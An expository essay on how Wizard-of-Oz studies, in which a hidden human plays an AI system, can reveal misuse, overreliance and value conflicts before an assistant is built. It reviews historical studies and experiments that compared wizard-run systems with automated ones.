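# Using Wizard-of-Oz studies to find failures of AI assistants before they are built

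## How a Wizard-of-Oz study works and which failures it is meant to find

A Wizard-of-Oz study is an experiment in which people use what they think is an automated system while a hidden human produces some or all of its behaviour. Researchers call the hidden person the wizard, after the man behind the curtain in L. Frank Baum's 1900 novel *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. The method lets a team watch people use a system before anyone builds it. Designers have mostly applied it to systems that take requests in ordinary language, such as telephone information lines, travel agencies and voice-controlled robots, usually to learn how people will phrase those requests.

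An AI assistant, a program that answers questions and carries out tasks on request, is well suited to the same kind of study. A harder question is whether a team can find out, before the assistant exists, how people will abuse it, where they will trust it too much and whose interests it will conflict with. The method appeals mostly because a team can rewrite a wizard's script in an afternoon but cannot change a product already in people's homes that quickly.

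### One session, step by step

Researchers choose participants according to who will use the finished system. Kelley's *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* describes an electronic calendar designed for people with little experience of computers. In the early 1980s he tried it out on a Jesuit priest, a symphony conductor, an auto repair manager and a US senator's appointments secretary. Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg, in *Wizard of Oz Studies*, wanted people who knew something about the subject, such as holiday travel, but had never used the system, because practised users would already have adapted to it.

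Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020) wanted to know how laboratory workers would give spoken orders to a robot vacuum cleaner. Each of the 21 participants stood in a food chemistry laboratory with three piles of debris on the floor. The researchers filmed the sessions. Their paper, *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, gives the clearest record of how a session works and shows what the participant saw alongside what the wizard did.

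As a cover story, a researcher tells the participant that the robot obeys spoken commands, that its name is "robovac", and that there is no right or wrong way to instruct it. A second researcher, the wizard, sits in the same room with a laptop and pretends to be an observer. The participant sees only the robot and hears a synthetic voice. Other studies give the participant a screen. *Laying Down the Yellow Brick Road* (Bonial, Marge and colleagues, 2017) simulated a search robot in a remote building. Participants saw a map of the robot's position, the last photograph from its camera, and a chat window with text that appeared to come from the robot. They also received a list of the robot's abilities.

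The wizard controls the vacuum cleaner with a laptop and a tablet. The laptop has a list of prepared replies, some with blanks to fill in, and software that speaks them aloud. The tablet runs the manufacturer's app, which starts, stops and docks the robot. Setting a cleaning zone in the app can take half a minute, so the wizard has already selected the zone in front of the dock, which most people pick first. When one participant says "robovac, move forward and clean", the wizard marks the start of the scenario in the log, opens the reply "Ok, I will clean [zone] now", types "forward", presses enter and taps the start button on the tablet. A little over four seconds after the request, the laptop speaks the reply and the robot leaves its dock.

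Rules limit how much the wizard improvises. In the vacuum study, the wizard had to answer any order to clean that didn't name a place with "Where should I clean?" The list of valid commands did not include "move" at first, but when a participant used it, the wizard accepted it on the spot. The decision was recorded on a sticky note and applied to all later participants. Bonial and colleagues had a stricter test: an instruction needed a clear action and a clear endpoint. The first wizard passed instructions that met this test to a second wizard, who drove the robot by joystick, and asked for clarification of the rest. The researchers used two people because a single wizard had struggled with both jobs in pilot trials.

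Wizards make mistakes even when they have rules to follow. Another participant in the vacuum study told the robot, "I'm going to direct you to a new area to clean", and the wizard, with about a second to decide, sent "Sorry, I don't understand your request". Porcheron and colleagues concede that the script arguably called for "Where should I clean?" The participant could not have known whether the reply came from a limit of the machine or a person's mistake.

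Researchers log everything. The vacuum study kept two camera recordings, a recording of the wizard's screen and the software's own record of replies. *The Wizard of Oz* (Green and Wei-Haas, 1985) describes an early program for personal computers that the pair built for students designing a home banking service. The program stored every line with the number of seconds since the previous one. Long gaps showed where people had stopped to think, which helped identify the messages that needed rewriting.

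After the session, the researcher interviews the participant. Kelley asked his participants about 16 topics, among them the program's accuracy, its speed and their reaction to faults. He also learned that nobody had seriously doubted that a machine was working alone, even though the "computer" made the occasional human spelling error. In the first series by Dahlbäck and colleagues, no one suspected a person either. In a later set of 60 dialogues, half of the participants knew from the start that a person was answering, and two of the other 30 or so suspected it.

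The study ends with a debriefing. Dahlbäck and colleagues told each participant what they had done and why, and offered to destroy the recorded dialogue. Some researchers object to the deception on ethical grounds, and guidelines from NECTAR, a usability handbook, advise telling people beforehand that a person operates the system. Dahlbäck and colleagues answer that people choose their words differently for a computer, largely without noticing, and so cannot imitate this on request. The study's frame is what participants are told about who or what operates the system, whether or not it is true.

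### What the early teams wanted to know before building

The technique is older than its name, and Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2024), in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, trace it to a 1971 test of a self-service airline ticket kiosk. The early study that drew the most attention was by John Gould and colleagues at IBM, who simulated a "listening typewriter" and published the work between 1981 and 1983. People dictated letters into a microphone. A skilled typist in another room typed what they said, and the words appeared one at a time on the speaker's screen if they were in the machine's supposed vocabulary. Saying "nuts" erased the last word, and "nuts 5" erased the last five. No computer at the time could recognise speech on that scale, and Gould's team wanted to find out whether people would accept such a machine if one existed.

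Kelley, then a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, coined the name around 1980. He recalls in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)* (Kelley, 2018) that a real curtain hid him from his participants. His question was narrower than Gould's. He wanted to know which words busy professionals would type to a calendar program, so that he could build its dictionary from their language rather than from a grammarian's model of it. He interviewed 23 professionals, wrote the database functions, and then did the language processing himself while he collected what people typed. He used that material to write a first language processor. Fifteen more people used it while he stepped in wherever it failed, and he enlarged the dictionary after each session. Finally, he tested the program on six new people without stepping in. It handled between 86 and 97 percent of their requests correctly, depending on how strictly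 one counts its errors.

By 1993 Dahlbäck and colleagues had gathered about 150 dialogues with simulated and real systems, including a wine adviser and a travel agency for the Greek islands, to describe how people talk to computers in general. They argued that only a simulation could show what people would say to a better machine. Speakers adapt to whomever they address, so conversations between humans would not show how people talk to a computer, and users of existing programs had already adapted to those programs' limits. All three projects studied acceptance and language, and none set out to look for harm.

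### How much of the machine the wizard plays

Kelley's project began with a full wizard, a person who produces all the behaviour under study. His first simulation had no language software, so he interpreted each request and wrote each answer himself.

A partial wizard does only some of the work and leaves the rest to software. Good, Whiteside and colleagues developed an e-mail program this way. Novices typed whatever commands came to mind, the software carried out the ones it recognized, and a hidden operator translated the others into commands it could execute. To the user, the program seemed to understand. After each round the team added more of the novices' commands to the software, so the operator had less to do.

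A wizard can also edit what software has produced. The wizard in the travel agency simulation did something similar, choosing a passage from about 40 pages of stored text, which they could correct in an editing window before the customer saw it. Schlögl and colleagues propose taking this further in spoken translation, where a person can fix a speech recogniser's mistakes before they reach the translation program. People can often understand a sentence despite a misheard word, but translation software may turn that word into nonsense. A language model can now also draft the wizard's replies, or replace the wizard altogether.

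When a wizard simulates the whole assistant, every mistake that participants encounter comes from a person or a script. The more of the real software a study includes, the more of its mistakes participants encounter.

### Misuse, overreliance and value conflict

Suppose a company plans a home assistant that will read a family's messages and buy things with a stored bank card. Ruth and Colin, who have a teenage son, are the kind of customers the company has in mind.

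Misuse is the use of an assistant to harm, deceive or abuse, or for purposes its makers forbid. Colin asks the assistant every evening who Ruth has written to and where she has arranged to meet them. The son has the assistant write to his school in his mother's name. The software may work perfectly in both cases. In a joking example from Green and Wei-Haas's sample log, an imaginary customer of the simulated bank announces a stickup, and the wizard refers him to the bank for assistance.

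Overreliance means accepting an assistant's output or action when it is wrong, or giving it tasks it cannot do. Suppose a fraudulent message demands payment of an overdue gas bill. The assistant treats it as genuine and prepares the payment, and Ruth approves it without opening the message, as she has approved forty others. She would be overrelying in the second sense if she let the assistant judge which messages from "the bank" are real when it has no way to check.

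A value conflict occurs when the assistant's actions clash with what a user, or another person affected, considers important. Suppose Ruth's sister writes that she is pregnant and asks Ruth to tell nobody, and the assistant then adds a pram to a shopping list that the whole family can read. Nobody has misused the assistant, and it has correctly inferred what Ruth may want to buy, but it has wronged her sister, who is not a customer.

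The categories overlap. If Ruth and Colin use the assistant to read their son's messages, that is misuse if the makers forbid it. If the makers advertise it as a feature for parents, the son's objection is still a value conflict, and some people would still call the practice abusive. A team therefore has to decide in advance which uses are forbidden and whose objections count, or two people reading the same log will report different failures.

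### Why a simulation may show some causes better than others

Similar failures can have different causes, and some start from what people already expect or want. Colin's wish to keep watch on Ruth depends only on his belief that the software can do what he asks, not on its quality, and a wizard can create that belief on the first day. Kelley's interviews revealed ordinary preferences in this way. His calendar filled in missing details, taking "11 till 2" to mean late morning to early afternoon. Twelve people liked the shortcut or did not mind it, and five disliked it, one of them because "I don't like a machine telling me what I think". A team does not always need a simulation to find such preferences. The professionals Kelley interviewed before building anything had already rejected a calendar that required an ending time for every appointment.

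Other failures start with a mistake by the machine, and a human stand-in may hide them. When Kelley tested his finished program without a wizard, it stored three wrong appointments because one participant typed "630" instead of "6:30". He blamed the program, reasoning that any human would have understood. A wizard simulating the whole program would have understood too, so the fault would not have appeared. Wizards also introduce faults of their own. Of the 20 researchers and designers whom Schlögl and colleagues interviewed, nine named delay as a difficulty and seven named inconsistent behaviour. Dahlbäck and colleagues found consistency hardest to maintain when they simulated a system that gives advice, which is much of what an AI assistant does. Researchers can plant an error by choosing beforehand a mistake for the simulated assistant to make, and then observe who notices. But they must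 first guess what kind of mistake the real system would make, and the result doesn't show how often it would make it.

Long use is a third cause. Ruth's habit of careless approval formed over forty uneventful payments. Kelley's six final participants spent an average of 65 minutes with his program. In his interviews, eight people said they already trusted it with their appointments, and five wanted more experience first. These are first impressions, and Kelley wrote that only a longer study could show how the program would hold up with regular users. Wizards make such a study expensive, because somebody has to be on duty whenever the participant wants the assistant. The NECTAR guidelines recommend short sessions because wizards tire.

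A laboratory study may miss even some of users' wishes and expectations. Dahlbäck and colleagues trusted role-playing participants to use pronouns as they normally would, but urged caution about their goals and plans, because someone pretending to buy a holiday may not weigh the alternatives as a real buyer would. Someone who intends to spy on a spouse has more reason to behave differently in front of a researcher. Privacy also limits which tasks can be studied. The Linköping team gave up on simulating a tax adviser partly because people would not bring their own tax affairs into an experiment, and a family's messages and card payments are at least as private.

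## When a human can stand in for an assistant that does not exist

*Design by simulation*, part of a 1997 handbook on spoken language systems, sets out three conditions for a useful simulation. They go back to *Simulating speech systems*, a review by Fraser and Gilbert (1991). First, a human must be able to imitate the future system realistically. Second, the team must be able to specify the system's behavior in detail before the experiments begin. Third, participants must keep believing they are dealing with a computer.

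The handbook's examples are telephone timetables, hotel bookings and home banking. All three conditions are harder to meet for an assistant built on a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text.

### Doing the machine's work

*Design by simulation* warns against simulating a system that has to do heavy database work, because no person can do it in a realistic time. Language-model assistants do a lot of this kind of work. If Ruth wants a list of every household bill that has gone up in three years, software can search her messages while she waits, but a wizard would need an afternoon.

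Researchers can make it easier for a person to play the assistant by narrowing the task. For example, they can write twenty messages for an imaginary family and work out sensible replies before the participant arrives. Dahlbäck and colleagues gave their wizards a menu item that sent "Wait ..." at once, which gave them time to look for the answer. For a simulation about used cars, they connected the wizard to a real database and provided menus that filled in most of each query.

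Such aids depend on predictable requests. A participant with a general assistant may ask for a letter to the school, then tax advice, then a recipe in Portuguese. A person can therefore play an assistant that only sorts the family's bills much better than one that takes any request.

### Knowing how the assistant will behave

The second condition is harder to meet, because a wizard often needs more detailed instructions than a programmer does. *Design by simulation* gives the example of a speech recogniser that gets 95 percent of words right. Its builders don't need to know which words it will miss, but a wizard would have to fail at random on one word in twenty, and in the same way as the program. The handbook calls this "almost impossible". If the wizard types fast enough, software can garble the right share of the typed words. But some recognisers improve during a call as they adapt to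 the speaker's voice, and a person has virtually no chance of imitating that.

The condition is also circular, since one purpose of the simulation is to find out what the system should do. To get around this, the handbook recommends working in rounds. In the first, the wizard uses full human abilities but speaks in a distorted voice. Researchers then draw a vocabulary and some rules from what people said, and these restrict the wizard in the next round. Dahlbäck and colleagues chose not to restrict their wizards this way, because nobody in 1993 could say which weaknesses future programs would have and because they thought people were extremely bad at consistently playing a speaker with limited abilities. That was a sensible choice for studying how people would talk to a good machine, but a study of overreliance needs a machine that makes mistakes.

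*Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design* (Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2020) names two difficulties that make the problem worse for AI products. One is uncertainty about what the system will be able to do, and how well. Yang and colleagues find that this uncertainty is greatest at the start of a project, and a working system reduces it. A Wizard-of-Oz study usually comes at the start, so the team writes the wizard's script when it knows least about what the system will be able to do.

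The other difficulty is the complexity of the output. A designer can draw a screen for each of a face detector's few fixed answers, but not for every reply that an e-mail-writing program might produce. The program's behaviour may also keep changing after release as it learns from its users. Yang and colleagues sort AI systems into four levels of design complexity, and conclude that rule-based simulators work for the lower two levels but not the upper two. An assistant that writes whatever a household asks for belongs in the upper two levels.

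A full specification of Ruth's assistant would have to include how often the program will mistake a fraudulent gas bill for a real one, and whether it will infer from a single message that her sister is pregnant. The team can only guess at the answers and base the wizard's script on those guesses.

Designers have tried to make Wizard-of-Oz simulations more realistic. In *Sketching NLP* (2019), Yang, Cranshaw and colleagues devised a quick Wizard-of-Oz method while designing a writing assistant, and stressed the need to stay within the limits of language software. Collisson and Hardiman, in advice published by Microsoft, warn that perfect prototypes draw over-optimistic reactions and recommend including several kinds of error. *Wizard of Errors* (2022) introduces a tool that lets a wizard simulate a computer vision model's mistakes, but several difficulties still kept the design students who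 tried it from representing those mistakes realistically.

### Keeping participants convinced

Hiding the human takes few precautions in typed conversation, according to *Design by simulation*, though it may help to send the text a line at a time so that participants don't see it appear at typing speed. In speech, the human's voice needs a synthesiser or some other disguise. Participants sometimes conclude on their own that they are talking to a computer, as they did when Fraser and Gilbert (1991), in *Effects of system voice quality on user utterances in speech dialogue systems*, told them nothing about the nature of a simulated flight information service.

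More recent evidence comes from *Vero* (Schecter, Hohenstein and colleagues, 2023), a method for studying teams that meet by video. The researchers gave small teams an "AI teammate" that was really a student with a covered camera. The team saw an animated figure, which the student controlled by switching video backgrounds, and heard the student's natural voice. An introductory video made it plausible that this was an AI. It included a clip of Google's chief executive presenting Duplex, a program that booked a haircut by telephone in a humanlike voice. In the video, the researchers also said that Vero was classified, to explain why nobody had heard of it, and that it had many voice settings, to explain the students' different accents.

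The teams thought up uses for a common object and ranked 15 items by their value for survival on the moon. Afterwards, participants had to say whether Vero was most likely a technology, a human or something else, and 154 of the 168 chose technology.

That figure needs some discounting, partly because the researchers called Vero an AI teammate throughout, in the surveys as well as the video. An earlier paper on the same study, *Vero*, by Hohenstein, Larson and colleagues, also reports that the analysis left out another 252 people, who had completed only the screening survey or part of the main one. If doubters were more likely to give up, the true share of believers is lower. Attitudes to technology made no significant difference to belief, but only 14 people chose "human", so the study could have missed quite a large effect. Eight of the 14 were among the 61 participants most at ease with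 technology, and six were among the other 105.

The participants' reasons matter more for today's assistants. Almost a quarter said Vero resembled something they already knew, such as Siri or Google. About a fifth mentioned its limited knowledge and abilities, and others mentioned its canned answers or delays. These participants mistook the wizards' shortcomings for a machine's. People who use a fluent chatbot every day expect quick, long and well-informed answers, so the same shortcomings might now reveal the wizard or make the assistant look poor. However, a natural voice needs less explanation now than it did then.

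### Which way the differences push the findings

Even a convincing wizard behaves differently from a program, and each difference can make a failure look more or less common than it will be in the finished assistant. Experiments have measured how delay affects reliance, but for most of the other differences, researchers can only infer the direction of the bias.

Wizards are slow, and timing accounted for a quarter of the problems reported by the students playing Vero. A pause gives Ruth time to open the fraudulent gas bill before she approves it, so a slow simulation probably understates overreliance. Misuse may look rarer too, because Colin may lose interest in spying if each answer takes two minutes. A participant who sees the assistant starting to add a pram to the family's shopping list can also stop it, whereas a program would already have added the pram.

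A wizard knows less than a language model about tax law or Portuguese, but usually more about people. Participants learn to check the wizard's answers because of the gaps in factual knowledge, which also frustrate anyone who wants expert help with something harmful. The wizard's understanding of people mainly hides value conflicts. For example, most wizards who read that Ruth's sister wants her pregnancy kept quiet would automatically leave the pram off the list, so the conflict would never arise. This understanding can also exaggerate overreliance, because a wizard who always understands what Ruth means earns trust that the finished program may not deserve.

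Dahlbäck and colleagues could contrast flexible people with rigid computers, but language models have blurred that contrast because they can answer the same question differently at different times. A wizard's answers vary with mood and experience, while a model's vary with chance and the wording of the request. Rewording a refused request may get a different result from a model, but a wizard remembers refusing it, so the simulation makes misuse look harder than it is. An erratic wizard also makes users more cautious, which reduces overreliance. Differences between wizards can also hide a value conflict, such as a slight against one group of users that a single program would repeat to everyone in the group. Schecter and colleagues found no significant differences in the average length of what their 23 wizards said, but similar length doesn't show that the wizards gave similar answers.

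Wizards and language models make different kinds of errors. Wizards mistype and press the wrong button, and participants can often tell. A language model's worst errors include false statements in fluent prose, so a study with only human slips will find people more alert to errors than they will be at home. In cases of misuse, the important error is granting a request that the makers meant to forbid. A wizard who sees through Colin's excuse for reading Ruth's messages will refuse him, whereas a program might not. Software can also offend in ways a person would hardly think of, such as by reading the sister's message aloud to a visitor who asks if there is any news.

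A wizard may remember less or more than the assistant would. An assistant may keep every message for years, which lets Colin ask in June where Ruth was on a night in March, and lets it repeat things that a guest has long forgotten saying. A wizard can't show either behavior in a one-hour session. Other assistants lose the start of a long conversation. Ruth may assume that hers still has her son's nut allergy on record when it orders a cake. A wizard who heard about the allergy half an hour ago will remember it, so no one will notice Ruth's overreliance.

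A program does not tire, so Colin can put the same request to it fifty times at two in the morning. He cannot do this to a human wizard in a laboratory, so the study misses persistent misuse. Fatigue also distorts the study of overreliance. A tired wizard makes more mistakes late in the session, so participants grow warier just when a reliable program would be making them careless. A short session also cannot show whether the son would come to hate living with a device that is always listening.

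One wizard serves one person or one team, while a single program may serve millions. This difference doesn't necessarily distort estimates of how often an individual overrelies on the assistant or misuses it, but the study misses harms that depend on scale. A deployed assistant can give the wrong benefits deadline to every household that asks, or write to thousands of strangers for one swindler. Some value conflicts also arise only with many users, such as when every assistant in a town tries to book the same doctor's appointment.

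Most of these biases make failures look rarer, but participants who play around in the laboratory can make misuse look more common. Dahlbäck and colleagues had the impression that some participants dropped their task to experiment with what the system could do. One student who played Vero reported that teammates "messed around with Vero because they thought it was an AI". If a team counts every outrageous request as misuse, it may include requests that people made out of curiosity about something new.

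### Replacing the wizard piece by piece

The original method included a test of the simulation. Kelley enlarged his calendar program until it could do his job, then tested it without his help. Thill (2026) explains in *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* that each piece of code takes over something the wizard used to do, and the system as a whole should perform no worse than before. The work is finished when no wizard is left. If performance falls, either the code is faulty or the wizard had been supplying an ability that nobody had written down. Kelley's program misread "630" for the second reason.

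To apply the test to overreliance, a team would have to measure people's behaviour as well as the system's. It could let software judge which of Ruth's bills are genuine, keep the wizard for everything else, and see whether participants still approve as many fraudulent payments. Building that software first delays the result, but the team can still get it before the company builds the rest of the assistant.

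Thill argues that research on robots has largely lost this purpose. Researchers use a wizard to simulate abilities that are difficult or impossible to build, such as working out what another person believes, and then study how people respond to the robot. Since a wizard can act out any scenario, researchers don't have to choose a likely one. The paper is a polemic, and Thill gives no count of studies that skip the replacement step. Laurel Riek's earlier review, from 2012, is consistent with the argument. Only about a quarter of the 54 Wizard-of-Oz experiments with robots it covered reported using the method in repeated rounds.

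Some developers still plan to remove the wizard. Thill mentions a proposal by Tom Williams and colleagues to use language models as "scarecrows", temporary substitutes for functions that nobody yet knows how to develop. *NexOz* describes an approach, tied to a manufacturing project, in which developers add AI components step by step to a system that a wizard helps run.

Riek also found that most of the papers described limits on what the wizard could say or do, but few described limits on what the wizard could understand, and very few reported training the wizard or measuring the wizard's mistakes. *Design by simulation* calls restricting one's understanding to the machine's level one of the wizard's hardest tasks. The handbook recommends setting a margin for cases where the wizard understands something the machine would have missed, and discarding every dialogue that exceeds it. Without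 these details about the wizard, readers can't tell whether a low rate of overreliance is due to the assistant's design or to an unusually careful wizard. Basic figures can also be inconsistent, as in the two accounts of the Vero study, which give 98 teams and 69 teams for the same 168 people.

### Deception and the failures nobody may stage

People in a Wizard-of-Oz study usually believe they are talking to a machine. Fraser and Gilbert opposed this deception on ethical grounds. Dahlbäck and colleagues answered that none of their participants had complained at the debriefing, and suggested that this might be because nobody had felt embarrassed. Those participants had asked about topics such as used cars and Greek hotels. Someone who has told the assistant about an affair, or asked it for help getting into a partner's messages, will feel differently on learning that a researcher read the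 conversation.

Schecter and colleagues let people withdraw from the study after the debriefing, which can remove evidence. The participants who behaved worst have the most reason to withdraw, and their sessions matter most to a study of misuse.

Other failures can't be simulated because it would be wrong for the wizard to act them out. A released assistant might recommend a dangerous dose of medicine, or miss signs that a user is in despair and continue helping with a shopping list. A wizard who knows that the dose is dangerous must not send it, and a wizard who thinks a participant is suicidal has to stop the session and get help. The simulation therefore leaves out some of the worst things the real assistant could do, and their absence from the log is not evidence that they are unlikely.

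Researchers can limit how much they deceive participants. A consent form can state that staff will read and record everything, without saying who writes the replies. This is more honest about privacy, though it may make participants more guarded. The simulated flight service shows that researchers do not always have to lie outright about the machine, and a debriefing can correct any false belief that remains.

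Harmless tasks can also replace dangerous ones. The team can ask a participant to pay the fraudulent gas bill with play money, or give them a wrong hotel date instead of a wrong dose. These tasks test whether people check a confident answer, but people would probably check more carefully if a mistake could hurt their child. A real crisis is harder to replace. An actor could play a desperate user to test whether the wizard follows the script, but the team would learn nothing about how desperate people use an assistant.

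## Experiments that compared a wizard with an automated system

A simulation's fidelity is how closely what researchers observe with it matches what happens with the real system. The most direct way to check it is to run the same assistant twice, once with a hidden person and once with software alone. Few teams have done this. The best-documented comparisons come from older speech systems: an on-screen health interviewer, a physics tutor and an android in Kyoto. Their developers measured how guarded people felt, how much they learned and how they spoke. They were not looking for misuse, overreliance or value conflicts, so the results bear on those failures only indirectly.

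### A health interviewer with two kinds of operator

Researchers at the University of Southern California developed SimSensei, an animated interviewer, to screen people for depression and other distress. The interview starts with easy questions, such as where the person is from, moves on to sleep and other symptoms, and ends with a pleasant question, such as what the person is most proud of. At first, hidden operators picked each question, nod and word of sympathy from a fixed library. The researchers then used a record of those choices to build a version that needed no operator.

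Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, used both a wizard-controlled and an automated interviewer in one experiment, and separately varied what they told participants about it. They told some participants that the interviewer was an artificial intelligence that would choose its responses by "a complex series of equations". They told others that it was like a puppet, and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. Both groups included some people whose interviewer was controlled by a wizard and some whose interviewer was automated. The experiment could therefore separate the effects of what people believe about the machine from the effects of what it does, which an ordinary Wizard-of-Oz study cannot do.

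The researchers kept 154 of the 239 recruits. They dropped 21 because the wizard had found out which story the participant had heard, and 64 who failed a check at the end, when they had to say whether a computer or a human had controlled the interviewer. The results therefore describe only people who accepted what they were told about who controlled the interviewer, and more than a quarter of the recruits did not.

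Among those people, the ones who believed a computer controlled the interviewer reported less fear of negative evaluation than the ones who believed a human did. They averaged 16.54 against 18.61 on a questionnaire with statements about, for example, being afraid that the interviewer would notice one's shortcomings. They also tried less hard to make a good impression, scoring 56.29 against 59.76 on a scale of impression management, though that result was borderline. One participant who had heard about the colleague in the other room complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

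The real operator made no detectable difference to either measure. Fear of negative evaluation averaged 17.19 with a wizard and 17.95 with software. People found the system more usable when a wizard ran it, whichever story they had heard. They rated its usability 73.85 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 67.16 when it ran alone. Gratch and colleagues put this down to the software's more frequent errors.

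The experiment doesn't establish that a wizard is as good as the real system for studying how guarded people feel, because it may have had too few participants to detect a real difference. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, average fear could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 point lower to 2.6 points higher with software in place of the wizard. The frame's effect was 2.07 points, which falls inside that range, so the operator may have mattered as much as the frame did. To show that wizard and software are equivalent, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how large a difference they could ignore, say one point, and then test enough people to rule out anything larger.

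The two operator groups may also have differed from the start, because the paper describes random assignment to the two stories but not to the wizard or the software.

The researchers also left out the nine of 97 automated sessions in which the software broke down, so their tests cover at most 145 people. This exclusion matters more for predicting failures, because a team looking for them would most want to read the missing sessions. It was reasonable for a study of what people believe, but it means that the study compared the wizard only with software that kept running. Nobody knows how people felt when the interviewer failed in the middle of a question about their symptoms. The usability gap would probably have been wider with those nine people included.

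Some evidence suggests that believing a system is automated changes people's behaviour as well as their feelings. *Beyond Likeability*, a review of research on artificial agents, describes an analysis by Gale Lucas and colleagues in which people revealed more sensitive information to an interviewer they believed was automated. This probably isn't independent confirmation, because Lucas's team also recruited 239 adults aged 18 to 65 and used the same interviewer, according to MD+DI, a trade magazine for the medical device industry.

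Other measures seem less sensitive to what participants are told about who is in control. In *People hesitate more, talk less to virtual interviewers than to human interviewers*, Faust and Artstein (2013) analysed 183 wizard-run interviews with the same character. In the later rounds, participants were randomly told either that the character was automatic or that a person controlled it, and the two groups did not differ detectably in how much they spoke or how often they said "uh" and "um". Ratings of robots can move in the opposite direction to candour. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, people found a robot more friendly and caring when they had been told that a person was controlling it remotely.

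In a study of misuse, participants' behavior can depend on whether they think a person is listening. Colin is more likely to ask the home assistant for Ruth's messages if he thinks no person will hear him ask. Researchers therefore need to check whether participants believed the cover story. *Personally speaking*, a study of what people tell a conversational assistant, classified only 13 of 27 participants as unaware of the human operator.

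### A physics tutor that lost its wizard

ITSPOKE, a tutor developed at the University of Pittsburgh, teaches basic mechanics by asking questions aloud and evaluating the spoken answers. Its designers wanted it to respond to doubt as well as mistakes. A student who hesitantly answers "gravity?" may be right without knowing why, so the adaptive version confirms the answer and then explains it.

The first test of this idea, in 2007, used a partial wizard. A hidden person listened to each answer and marked it as right or wrong and as sure or unsure, and the software did the rest. The 81 students had not taken college physics. They read a short text, took a test, worked through five problems with the tutor and took a second test. The researchers measured each student's gain as a share of the possible improvement, (second score − first score) / (1 − first score), so a student who rises from 50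 to 75 percent has a gain of 0.5.

Drummond and Litman (2011), in *Examining the Impacts of Dialogue Content and System Automation on Affect Models*, describe the four versions of the tutor in that experiment. The first gave extra explanation only after wrong answers, and the second also gave it after some right answers chosen at random. The third gave it after wrong answers and after right answers that the student was uncertain about. The fourth also responded to uncertainty, but in a more complicated way. The third version produced more learning than the others. Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011), in *Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive spoken dialogue tutoring system*, believed this result was the first demonstration that a computer tutor could improve learning by responding to uncertainty.

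In 2008 the team tested whether the gain would persist without the wizard. Seventy-two students used a fully automated tutor, and 19 used one that still had a wizard. A second paper by Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011), *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation*, reports the results for the automated tutor. Students with the adaptive version again learned more on average than students with the two non-adaptive versions, but the difference was significant only for a subset of students. The software was poor at detecting doubt, so students received fewer extra explanations than they should have. Students who received more of them did better, and the software's responses helped when it did recognise doubt.

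Responding to students' uncertainty improved learning in the wizard version, but in the automated version it helped only some students. Forbes-Riley and Litman later wrote in *Adapting to Multiple Affective States in Spoken Dialogue* (2012) that it had improved learning in both versions, without mentioning that limit.

Their next project allows a rougher comparison. They added a response to boredom, such as a progress chart or an easier question, and tested it first with a wizard. Students whose tutor responded to both doubt and boredom had an average gain of 0.58. Students in the 2007 experiment whose tutor responded to neither had averaged 0.38, a difference of 0.20. *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System* (Litman and Forbes-Riley, 2014) reports a later experiment that used the same combination and the same tests without a wizard. The corresponding gains were 0.53 and 0.47, a difference of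 less than 0.07, and the three versions compared did not differs significantly. The 0.20 difference should be treated with caution because it compares students from two separate experiments, and the researchers had removed one student with a negative gain from each group in the later one. Still, both projects suggest that the advantage shrinks when software, rather than a wizard, interprets what students say.

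The wizard study of uncertainty also failed to predict who would benefit from the automated tutor. Only women learned more from the adaptive tutor in the wizard study, whereas only men did in the automated study of 2014, and it was the response to boredom that helped them. Women whose automated tutor responded to both uncertainty and boredom averaged 0.48, against 0.55 for women whose tutor ignored their state, a difference that could be chance. Some of these groups were tiny (seven men had the version with both responses), and the tutor had changed between the studies. Even so, a team that relied on the wizard study to decide whom to build the tutor for would have chosen women, when only men learned more from the automated version.

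Drummond and Litman studied whether recordings made with a wizard can be used to train software to recognise doubt. They trained several detectors and tested each on 53 students from the automated sessions of 2008. A detector trained on 1,812 answers from that year's wizard sessions had an F1 score of 56.7, and one trained on 1,911 answers from automated sessions scored 58.8. F1 combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its verdicts that are right, and they averaged it over sure and unsure answers.

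The researchers ran no significance test because they had only one group of students to test on, and the 2.5-point difference could easily be noise. Neither detector performed well. Their average recall was 58.0 and 60.5 percent, while a program that called every answer "sure" would get 50 percent. If the difference is real, it probably comes from the way mistakes build up in a conversation. Both detectors learned from machine transcripts with the usual misheard words, but only in the automated sessions had a misheard answer changed what the tutor said next, and with it the student's mood. The difference could also come from the labelling, since the wizard labelled answers on the spot while an annotator labelled the automated sessions afterwards.

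The same problem would affect a home assistant feature that is meant to notice when Ruth approves payments without reading them and ask her to look again. A wizard who can hear her talking to her son while she approves a payment will spot this easily. The simulation would then measure how much the warnings reduce overreliance when detection is perfect, which it won't be in the product.

### How people talk to an android

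In *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors*, Elmers, Inoue and colleagues (2024) compared sessions in which ERICA, a humanlike conversational robot at Kyoto University, ran by itself with sessions in which a hidden operator spoke through it. In 100 automated and 109 wizard sessions, people talked to ERICA for five to eight minutes about subjects such as food, travel or the pandemic while it listened and responded. In another 44 automated and 29 wizard sessions, it conducted practice job interviews of about nine minutes. All participants were supposed to think that the robot was autonomous.

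The researchers split each person's speech at every pause of at least a fifth of a second and measured the resulting stretches. Fillers are words like "um", and backchannels are small noises, like "mhmm", that show someone is following.

| Participant's speech | Listening, automated | Listening, wizard | Job interview, automated | Job interview, wizard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per stretch | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
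| Characters per second | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Stretches with a filler | 26.9% | 30.0% | 46.1% | 30.1% |
| Stretches with a backchannel | 10.7% | 11.8% | 9.5% | 17.1% |
| Stretches with laughter | 2.4% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

In every setting, people talked faster, laughed more and made more encouraging noises with a wizard than with an automated system. They also spoke in longer stretches and used more fillers with a wizard when the robot was listening to them, but spoke in shorter stretches with fewer fillers when it was interviewing them for a job. A researcher therefore can't measure the wizard's effect in one task and use it to correct the results of another.

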